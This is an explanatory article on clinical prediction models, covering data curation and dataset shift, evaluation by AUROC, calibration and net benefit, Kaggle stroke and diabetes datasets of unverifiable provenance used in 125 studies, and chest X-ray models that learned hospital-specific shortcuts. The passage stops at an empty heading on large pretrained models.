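# Prediction models in life-and-death medical decisions: noisy data, data curation and evidence of safety

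## How clinical prediction models are built, tested and used

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or will have some outcome later (a prognostic model). Doctors have long used such models, including QRISK, which estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, and PREDICT, which estimates the chances of survival after breast cancer surgery. The older models are mostly regression equations. Many newer ones use machine learning methods such as random forests and neural networks, which can capture more complicated relations between variables but usually need more data. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, count more than 900 models for decisions about breast cancer alone, and observe that few prediction models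 reach routine practice.

Before a hospital lets a model guide care, it needs to know whether the records behind the model are sound and whether acting on the predictions helps patients. Suppose a hospital wants a warning when a patient on a general ward is likely to develop sepsis within the next 24 hours. Sepsis is organ damage caused by a faulty response of the body to an infection, and it can kill quickly.

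### From the record to the alert

Researchers build clinical prediction models from electronic health records, which contain laboratory results, vital signs, drug orders, nurses' observations, and diagnosis codes entered for billing. The tutorial *Challenges and recommendations for electronic health records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in handling these data. First, staff and devices collect them at the bedside. A data engineer then extracts them from the hospital's databases into a simpler set of tables. Finally, researchers prepare the tables for modelling, typically with one row for each patient at each moment of prediction. Most columns hold features, which are the facts known at that moment. One column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict and may differ from the true outcome.

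Training fits a formula to these rows. Logistic regression, the traditional method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and uses a fixed function to turn the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The computer searches for the weights that minimise the average error over all the training rows. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Ordinary neural network training works the same way, but with a far more complicated formula.

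On the ward, a new laboratory result or a timer triggers a prediction. The software repeats the extraction and preparation steps on the patient's current record, feeds the result to the model and gets back a probability. If the probability reaches the decision threshold, the level of risk at which staff are meant to act, an alert appears in the patient's chart. The extraction and preparation steps used on the ward have to match those that produced the training data, and many mistakes come from small mismatches. Albu and colleagues list more than forty challenges of this and other kinds, grouped into four stages of data curation, the choices that turn raw records into a dataset: cohort definition, outcome definition, feature engineering and data cleaning.

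Cohort definition determines which patients the dataset includes. Researchers building a version of the sepsis model for patients with pneumonia might select them by diagnosis code. But these codes are usually assigned after discharge, so they are unavailable on the day of admission, when the model should start making predictions. Some patients who later receive a pneumonia code were admitted for breathlessness or a fall. The model is therefore tested on a group that ward staff cannot identify in time to use it. Albu and colleagues advise researchers to select patients using only information available at the first prediction, such as the stated reason for admission, and never to exclude anyone because of a later event such as death.

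The researchers must also decide what counts as sepsis. Here too, diagnosis codes are an easy choice but often a bad one. They usually have no time attached, so researchers cannot tell from them whether the sepsis began on the second day or the ninth, which they need to know to build a model that warns 24 hours ahead. Coders also work with reimbursement in mind. They miss some conditions, overstate others, and sometimes enter a disease that the doctors had only considered. A published clinical definition, applied by a program to laboratory results and vital signs, does provide a time of onset, but it takes more effort to use, and two programmers can implement the same definition differently.

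Feature engineering turns the stream of measurements into columns, and the usual mistake is in the timing. Suppose a nurse draws blood for a culture at eight on Monday morning, and the laboratory reports bacteria on Tuesday afternoon. If the researchers file the result under Monday at eight, the model's Monday prediction will use information nobody had until Tuesday. The model will look very accurate in testing and lose that accuracy on the ward. Albu and colleagues recommend extracting both times. The features should use the time the result entered the system, and the label should use the time of the blood draw, because the result describes the patient's state at the draw.

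Data cleaning can be too thorough. If a temperature probe in a bladder catheter slips and records 32 °C for a while, a careful researcher might correct the reading by hand. Nobody will do this on the ward, so a model fitted to corrected temperatures will receive uncorrected ones. A better fix is one that a program can repeat at the moment of prediction, such as taking the highest temperature of the past 24 hours. Albu and colleagues suggest leaving some rare errors uncorrected.

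Their list is based on a selective reading of the literature and the group's own experience, and it covers structured data from a single hospital. It does not rank the mistakes by the harm they do, and some small leaks of later information may hardly matter. Someone who receives only the finished table cannot see most of these mistakes. For example, they cannot tell from a column of times whether it records when blood was drawn or when the result was reported. This is one reason to ask for a dataset's provenance, the record of when, where, why, how and from whom the data were collected. Collins and colleagues also want it as a safeguard against fabricated data.

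### Wrong labels, gaps and shifts

Even careful curation leaves some errors in the labels, known as label noise. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024), a scoping review, attributes label noise to causes such as expert disagreement and the use of software to extract labels from records. Its effect depends on which cases are mislabelled. If coders miss half of all sepsis cases at random, a model that fits these labels perfectly will put every patient's risk at half its true value but still rank the patients correctly. If they miss cases mainly on the surgical wards, the model will underestimate surgical patients' risk, and the ranking will be wrong too. Adding more data of the same quality would not fix either problem.

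Clinical data are seldom missing by chance. Staff measure what they think is worth measuring. A doctor may order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, for example, so a missing result is itself information about the patient. Albu and colleagues also describe gaps unrelated to illness, such as those that occur at weekends because fewer nurses are on duty to record data. Collins and colleagues advise against dropping patients with incomplete records, which shrinks the dataset and can bias the model. Alternatives include imputation, which fills each gap with one or more plausible values, and adding a column that marks whether a value is missing. The best choice depends on whether values will also be missing when the model is in use, as they will be on a hospital ward.

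Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it meets in use. The standard notation writes X for the features and Y for the outcome, and Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, which introduces a software library for measuring shifts, distinguish three kinds:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes. The hospital opens a geriatric ward and its patients are now older, but a patient with given features runs the same risk as before.
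- In prior shift, or label shift, P(Y) changes. Infections rise in winter and more patients develop sepsis, while the signs of sepsis stay the same.
- In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, that is, the risk for a patient with given features. A new treatment halts infections that used to progress, so the same chart now means less danger.

Changing the definition of a disease can have the same effect as introducing a new treatment. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose official criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. Two identical patients, one assessed before the change and one after, could be labelled differently.

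The three kinds of shift are harder to separate in a hospital than in theory. A prior shift, for example, also makes the predicted risks inaccurate. If the share of ward patients with sepsis doubles from 8% to 16% and the disease presents in the same way, Bayes' rule turns a predicted risk of 10% into a true risk of nearly 20%. Butler and colleagues think that mixed shifts are the rule in healthcare, and they warn that the statistics alone may not reveal the cause. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. The investigators notice that the input data differ and reweight them, but this barely helps. The model fails because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be calibrated. Such a failure can be what Fernández-Narro and colleagues call a "silent failure", in which the software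 keeps producing predictions, without any warning, after the conditions it depends on no longer hold.

Developers can respond to bad data by improving it or by training the model in a way that makes the faults matter less. They can improve the data by having experts review doubtful labels, agreeing on one definition of the outcome, or calibrating the monitors. A robust algorithm is a training method designed to maintain performance despite label noise or dataset shift. The scoping review suggests starting with simple versions, such as loss functions (measures of error that training minimises) that are less sensitive to wrong labels, lower weights for suspect examples, and curriculum learning, which presents the training examples in a planned order, usually the easy ones first.

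Both approaches have drawbacks. Expert review is slow, and experts make mistakes too. If the hospital wants to check the model a year later, it should use the same experts and the same procedure, which Albu and colleagues call rarely feasible. Robust training takes less labour but relies on an assumption about what the faults in the data are like. For instance, a method that gives less weight to every example with a large error will treat a coding mistake and a real patient with an unusual form of sepsis the same way, even though that patient may be the one who most needs the alert.

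### Ranking, risk and false alarms

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 patients whose data were not used to train it. The model makes one prediction for each patient, and the decision threshold is 10%. Eighty of the patients later develop sepsis.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (risk of 10% or more) | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| No alert | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

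Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the model raised an alert, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it raised no alert, 780 of 920, or 85%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 60 of 200, or 30%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity are calculated for patients grouped by outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. Positive predictive value is calculated for patients with an alert, and the alert is all that the nurse has at that point. It also falls when the disease is rarer. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 40 cases among the 1,000 patients, about 17% of the alerts would be correct.

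All three figures describe the model at a single threshold. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk across all thresholds. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will develop sepsis.

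A model can rank patients very well but estimate their risks badly. Suppose four patients have predicted risks of 40%, 30%, 8% and 5%, and the first two develop sepsis. Each patient with sepsis ranks above each patient without it, so the AUROC is 1. If every prediction is divided by ten, the risks become 4%, 3%, 0.8% and 0.5%. The AUROC is still 1 because the order is the same, but an alert with a threshold of 10% now misses both patients with sepsis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a similar example for prostate cancer, in which a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4%, declines a biopsy, and may have an aggressive tumour that goes undetected.

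Milder versions of this occur in practice. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women described by Van Calster and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.91, which is high, but 23% more women had cancer than its risk estimates implied. Developers can often correct such an error by recalibration, which adjusts the risks without changing the ranking, but someone has to check for the error first. According to the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, appraisals of machine learning models across medicine have repeatedly found that studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

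A calibration check can also mislead, because it relies on labels too. In the hospital whose coders overlook half of all sepsis cases, the model predicts half the true risk, but it appears perfectly calibrated because only half the cases are recorded.

### When to act

The 10% threshold in the example needs a justification, and it has to come from the harm that each kind of error does. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here needless blood tests and antibiotics, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a case of sepsis that goes untreated. For a patient whose risk is x, treatment has an expected cost of C_FP × (1 − x), and leaving the patient alone has an expected cost of C_FN × x. Treatment is the better choice when x exceeds

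p = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case does nine times as much harm as a needless treatment, then p = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10.

Different decisions call for very different thresholds. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts statins, where unnecessary treatment does fairly little harm and a low threshold makes sense, with major cancer surgery, where the threshold should be higher. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Its benefit equals its harm at a risk of 10%; if it cut the risk by a fifth, they would be equal at 5%. Doctors may reasonably disagree about such trade-offs, and for ADNEX, clinicians from several countries arrived at thresholds from 5% to 40%. Ward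 staff can also wait for another test, an option the formula leaves out. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) adds this option with a rule that the clinician should decide now if the expected cost of doing so is no greater than the cost of the test plus the expected cost after it.

The same weighing of errors yields a single score for the whole model. Net benefit counts the true positives (TP) among n patients and subtracts the false positives (FP), each at the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

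net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

For the ward model this gives 60/1,000 − (140/1,000) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.060 − 0.016 = 0.044. The model is as useful as a method that finds 44 cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Treating nobody scores zero, and treating everybody scores 0.080 − 0.920 × 0.1/0.9 = −0.022. A model should beat both, because a hospital could adopt either policy without a model.

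*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two ways to make these comparisons without a formula. A model beats treating nobody if the outcome is more common than the threshold among the patients it flags. It beats treating everybody if the outcome is less common than the threshold among the rest. The ward model passes both checks at its 10% threshold, because the outcome occurs in 30% of flagged patients and 2.5% of the others. The checks also show how poor calibration does harm. A model that overestimates risk can flag so many patients who won't have the outcome that treating nobody would be better. A model that underestimates risk can miss so many who will have it that treating everybody would be better. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and did worse than a biopsy for every man at elevated risk.

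A high AUROC does not settle whether a model is useful. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX found 414 of the 434 cancers and raised 164 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43. The difference is small on this scale, but it is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers, which few surgeons would call trivial. Both ways of stating the difference depend on the 10% threshold, which treats missing one cancer as being as harmful as nine unnecessary operations. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold is not based on real harms and benefits.

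Net benefit calculations also assume that staff will act on the alerts and that the treatment will work as hoped, so a calculation on old records is only one of several tests a model needs. Internal validation comes first and tests the model on patients from the same population as the training data. External validation then tests it on patients from another place or time, and the same model can perform very differently from one hospital to the next. The last test is an impact study, ideally a randomised trial, which compares the care and outcomes of patients treated with and without the model. A hospital may then set out all of this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

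## Stroke and diabetes models trained on data of unknown origin

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, was looking for datasets to use in his research on clinical prediction models. He found Kaggle, a website owned by Google where anyone can upload or download datasets. It had plenty of medical data, but he could not find out where the data had come from. With his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, and two other colleagues, he picked two popular datasets and traced how researchers had used them.

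One dataset covers just over 5,000 people, with columns such as body mass index, smoking status and marital status, and is used to predict stroke. The other has 100,000 rows and is used to predict diabetes. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) compared the documentation of both datasets with the nine provenance items in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction model studies. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and the datasets scored 0 out of 9 (QUT, 2026). Yet they found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models from these datasets.

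According to ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian summary of a news report in *Nature*, a Spanish data scientist uploaded the stroke table and attributed it to a confidential source. A data engineer in India uploaded the diabetes table and declined to name its source, citing privacy rules.

### Signs that the patients may not be real

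The contents of the tables made the team more suspicious. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. ERR Novaator reports that the 100,000 people in the diabetes table have only 18 different blood glucose values.

Real records have gaps because clinicians test selectively and patients miss appointments or drop out of studies. Real measurements also vary. Laboratories commonly report glucose to the nearest milligram per decilitre, and adult values run from about 70 to well over 300, so 100,000 people should produce far more than 18 distinct values. Two people with the same age and smoking status will seldom also have the same body mass index and glucose level.

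Each of these patterns could have an innocent cause. Someone may have deleted every incomplete row before uploading the table, rounded the glucose values to protect privacy, or recorded several visits by one patient as separate rows. The patterns are also not fully independent, because two rows match by chance more often when a column can take fewer values. Given these patterns, neither table looks like an untouched extract from medical records, but we cannot tell from them whether somebody heavily cleaned real data or made the data up. Gibson and colleagues say only that nobody can verify the data as authentic.

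The stroke table may be unsuitable for a hospital even if every row describes a real person. It has no dates, so nobody can tell whether staff measured a patient's glucose before or after the stroke, and a stroke can itself raise blood glucose. A model trained on measurements taken afterwards would learn to recognise people who have already had a stroke, which does not help prevent one. Kidney research has a related problem. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that 60 of 169 studies used the same public 400-case dataset or a copy of it. All 60 detected existing disease rather than predicting later disease.

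### Why a good test result proves nothing here

Researchers who used these tables could follow the usual advice on internal validation and still learn nothing about patients. For example, someone could write a short program that generates 5,000 fictional people, gives each an age, and assigns a stroke to 2% of those under 60 and 12% of everyone else. A researcher downloads the table, trains a model on 4,000 randomly chosen rows, and tests it on the other 1,000. The model learns the program's two percentages. About 12% of the older group in the test rows have a stroke, as the model predicted, so its calibration is excellent. It also has a positive net benefit at a decision threshold of 10%.

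Suppose the researcher's hospital adopts the model, and only 3% of its patients over 60 are going to have a stroke. The model will still put their risk at 12% and flag all of them, although their true risk is far below the threshold. The random split could not have revealed this error, because both parts of the table came from the same program. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the results, would miss it for the same reason. A larger table would not correct the error either, because the model would only estimate the program's wrong percentages more precisely.

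Duplicate rows make the test even easier. If a row appears twice in a table and a random fifth of the rows go into the test set, a copy in the test set will have its duplicate in the training data about four times out of five. A flexible model can memorise the answer, which raises its score without improving its predictions for new patients.

External validation on patient data of known origin could expose the fault. A model trained on invented data might even pass, since whoever invented the data probably knew that strokes become more common with age. But all the evidence for the model would then come from the validation dataset, so the researchers would have done better to start with that one.

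The second dataset also has to be independent of the first, which is hard to establish when people copy and merge public tables. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) combines three Kaggle datasets on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions into 143,960 "patient records". The merged table has a DOI, a permanent identifier like those given to journal articles. If the suspect stroke table is one of the three, a researcher could train a model on the original, test it on the merged version, and report the result as external validation even though the test data included some of the same rows.

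### How the tables gained a reputation

Kaggle awards rankings and badges to users whose datasets become popular, and Barnett notes that people may put these on their CVs. Researchers under pressure to publish also have reasons to download ready-made datasets. Gibson told The Medical Republic, in *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, that collecting data takes a great deal of time and money, so finding existing data speeds up research dramatically.

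Some authors described where the stroke data came from, although the dataset itself gave no origin. Two papers mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, another credited organisations including the World Health Organization, another clinical volunteers, and another electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey. These accounts cannot all be right. Barnett told Retraction Watch that most of the authors were "clearly lying". Some may have repeated a claim they had read elsewhere. Someone who read only one of these papers would have had no reason to doubt the data.

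When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, one paper's corresponding author defended the dataset by citing 25 other articles that had used it. This shows that the dataset is popular, but it would be evidence of quality only if some of those 25 groups had checked where the data came from.

Gibson and colleagues found 86 review articles that cite the models. Barnett speaks of a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original papers. The systematic review *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* included ten articles that used Kaggle data, compared with three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. A doctor who reads only a review's ranking of algorithms would not know that some of the scores may be based on fabricated patient data.

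Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that in early July 2026 a new preprint justified its use of the stroke table by calling it "widely adopted" and saying that more than 100 research articles had used it. The figure came from Barnett's work on why nobody should use the table.

### From papers to patients

The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. One of the modellers, the Indian computer engineer M. Karpagam, defended her group's work by saying that developers often try out their methods on public data and that her group had not planned to draw clinical conclusions. This defence is fair for papers that only compare algorithms, which do limited damage even if their data are doubtful, but it does not cover most of the articles.

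Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had reached clinical practice, and a medical device patent cites another. Eleven more had become computer or phone tools with a user interface. Two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public when The Medical Republic wrote about them. No policy document cited any of the studies.

The evidence of clinical use seems to come mostly from the developers. Retraction Watch describes one article whose authors said that a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, another whose authors claimed that their model had correctly diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. None of this establishes how many patients the models have affected, since a developer may exaggerate or a clinic may have dropped a tool after trying it for a week. Exame's *Modelos de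 IA para doenças podem ter sido treinados com dados incertos* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a wrong diagnosis, though nobody has ruled one out. A missed stroke risk would be hard to trace to a calculator, because many people at high risk never have a stroke and some people at low risk do.

The 125 studies also cannot show how common the problem is. The team chose these two datasets because they were widely used and poorly documented, so they are not representative of medical data on Kaggle or of medical data in general. Barnett now plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether his group was "just unlucky".

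### What Kaggle and the journals did

A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the platform relies on its users to report where their data come from. The spokesperson said that synthetic data are legitimate there, but that the datasets are meant for benchmarking and development, "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". The two tables broke no rules, so Kaggle left them up. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped develop the provenance guidelines, agrees that a repository cannot control what people do with its data, but he thinks it should improve the documentation. Kaggle's position would be stronger if the stroke table had been labeled as synthetic, but its uploader attributed it to a confidential source, which suggests real patients.

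Kaggle did remove a third dataset, a folder of photographs that supposedly showed people with strokes, but only after a copyright complaint. Barnett and Gibson had found celebrities in it, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, and many people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke. Barnett told Kaggle that the images were "scientific nonsense", but that did not get them removed. He then matched four of them to an article in a Canadian dental journal. The journal complained, and by July 2026 the folder was gone. Its page now shows an error message with no explanation, so someone who downloaded the images last year would not learn from it that anything was wrong with them.

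Journals have been slow to act on the papers that used the stroke and diabetes tables. As of 10 July 2026, QUT counted seven retractions, or about one in eighteen of these papers. *Scientific Reports* had retracted three of the seven by the spring because the authors could not provide information about the data's origin or accuracy. Elsevier, which published nine of the papers, and MDPI, which published eleven, said they were investigating or would do so. At the end of July, Retraction Watch reported two more *Scientific Reports* retractions since its first article in May, though it is unclear whether QUT's count includes them. *Scientific Reports* has also withdrawn a paper that used the photographs. The stroke table is still online, and Barnett and Gibson want an expression of concern on every affected article.

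### The same gap in COVID-19 research

The findings did not surprise Van Calster, who had seen similar problems in models for COVID-19. He had worked on *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review led by Laure Wynants. Its first update, in 2020, covered 51 studies. In three, it was unclear where the COVID-19 data came from. Several used open repositories, including Kaggle, often without stating the version or the date of access, so the reviewers could not tell how far the datasets overlapped. When public collections of scans overlap, the same patient's image can end up in both the training and the test data, even if the collections have different names.

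A team that included Michael Roberts and Derek Driggs of the University of Cambridge reviewed 415 published tools that used chest X-rays and CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that none was fit for clinical use. According to IEEE Spectrum, only 62 passed two standard checks of reporting and quality, and 16 of those used scans of children as healthy controls without mentioning it. Since the patients with COVID-19 were adults, a model could score well by telling children from adults. In this case the scans presumably came from real children, and a sentence about their ages would have alerted reviewers to the problem.

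Reporting has remained poor since then. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a more recent review, found that adherence to the reporting guidelines was low overall and significantly lower for machine learning models than for conventional statistical ones.

### A minimum record

Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to make provenance reporting compulsory. A record that would have stopped the models described here could fit on a single page:

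- **Holder:** the hospital, registry or study that has the original records, and a contact there who can confirm it.
- **Place and time:** the country, the type of clinic, and the first and last dates of data collection.
- **Patients:** why the holder collected the data, who was eligible, and how many people the rows represent.
- **Measurements:** how and when staff measured each variable, who confirmed the outcome, and whether the measurements came before it.
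- **Changes:** any rounding, deletion, filling of gaps, merging or synthetic generation since then, with a version number.
- **Permission:** the ethics approval or other legal basis for sharing the data.

The stroke and diabetes tables would have failed the record's requirement to name the data holder. The photographs would have failed the requirement for a confirmed outcome, and the COVID-19 studies with children as controls would have had to state who was eligible. An uploader could lie, as some authors may have done about the Bangladeshi clinics. The record therefore needs a contact so that an editor can check with the hospital. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold the hospital's name, because naming it seldom identifies a patient. If a source must stay secret, researchers can still use the data to test software, but not to support a model intended for patients.

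Careful researchers already provide most of what such a record would contain. Nearly all of the 36 studies reviewed in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* reported their data sources, dates, settings and eligibility criteria. Researchers who cannot provide these details can say so. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, the researchers wrote that they could not confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients, and they treated the data only as a benchmark for methods.

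## Chest X-ray models that learned which hospital an image came from

A model can also fail when researchers know where every record came from. If one hospital contributes mostly sick patients and another mostly healthy ones, a model can predict the disease fairly well by recognising the hospital. Features of the image that reveal the hospital are then shortcuts, which means they predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

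Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network in Indiana. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted reports as positive when they mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

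The team trained neural networks on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both, and tested them on new patients. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each model trained on one hospital's images did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Within NIH or within Mount Sinai, a model trained on both was about as good as the one trained there alone. It looked far better, with an AUROC of 0.931, only when the test pooled images from the two hospitals. It also had the best score in Indiana, but that test had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

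### How a useless model gets a good score

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and 30% of A's patients and 1% of B's have pneumonia. Suppose also that a model ignores the lungs and gives every patient the average risk at their hospital, which is 30% at A and 1% at B.

| | Predicted risk | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30% | 300 | 700 | 0.50 |
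| Hospital B | 1% | 10 | 990 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 30% or 1% | 310 | 1,690 | 0.78 |

The pooled AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. In 57% of these pairs (300/310 × 990/1,690), the patient with pneumonia is from A and the other is from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 42%, both patients are from the same hospital, so they tie. The total is 0.57 + 0.21 = 0.78. A doctor at either hospital would learn nothing from this model, because it gives every patient at the same hospital the same predicted risk. The model would still pass a calibration check, because its predictions match the actual pneumonia rates of 30% at A and 1% at B.

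When Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai patients by hospital alone, the AUROC was 0.861. It was higher than in the example mainly because NIH, where pneumonia was rare, supplied more than twice as many test images as Mount Sinai.

A network that the team trained to recognise the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right differ between hospitals, but the network could also identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

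Using data from only one hospital does not remove the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

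A network may be able to recognise the hospital without using it to predict pneumonia. To test whether networks did use it, the team drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two large hospitals, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% at each hospital, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. With the two rates reversed, the figures were 0.849 and 0.683. Indiana had few cases, so each of its figures is uncertain, but the networks trained on the four unbalanced sets all did worse there than the one trained on the balanced set.

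### COVID-19 detectors

Early COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Their developers often took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources also distinguished positive images from negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) rebuilt a typical detector using 408 positive images from a public collection of journal figures and other online pictures, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

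The team then trained models on the Spanish images instead, expecting fewer shortcuts because those images all came from one region. These models also did well on new images from their own sources but poorly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different years.

The drop might also have occurred because the Spanish task was harder. Journals tend to print X-rays with clear signs of disease, while many people with a positive swab have normal lungs. To test this explanation, the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and using simpler networks did not reduce it either.

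They looked for the shortcuts in three ways. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often the left-right markers, arrows or image edges. They also trained a second kind of network to make negative images resemble positive ones and vice versa. It altered the lungs, but often the markers and borders too. Finally, they edited images by hand. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image divided the positive image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 and multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

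The half of the performance that remained in Spain did not necessarily come from signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also detect a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the chest, in images from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, a model that recognises men will keep part of its performance. They conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the performance, though they did not measure how much of the remaining half each shortcut explains.

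### Chest drains and untreated patients

Some shortcuts are available in almost every hospital. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain. An X-ray taken afterwards can show both the pneumothorax and the drain, and the drain is much easier to see.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. He then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but one already treated with a drain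 is usually benign, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

A test at another hospital could easily miss a model's reliance on chest drains, because that hospital also treats collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues had already warned that such a model might fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain.

An average score can hide a failure even when the model uses no shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a tired doctor is also most likely to overlook.

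Comparing a model's performance across sexes or age groups can reveal a problem but suggest the wrong cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between the sexes in pneumothorax detection. Chest drains were not equally common in men and women, and the gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers balanced the data for drains. Developers who had looked only at sex might have recruited more patients of one sex without addressing the cause.

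### Large pretrained models

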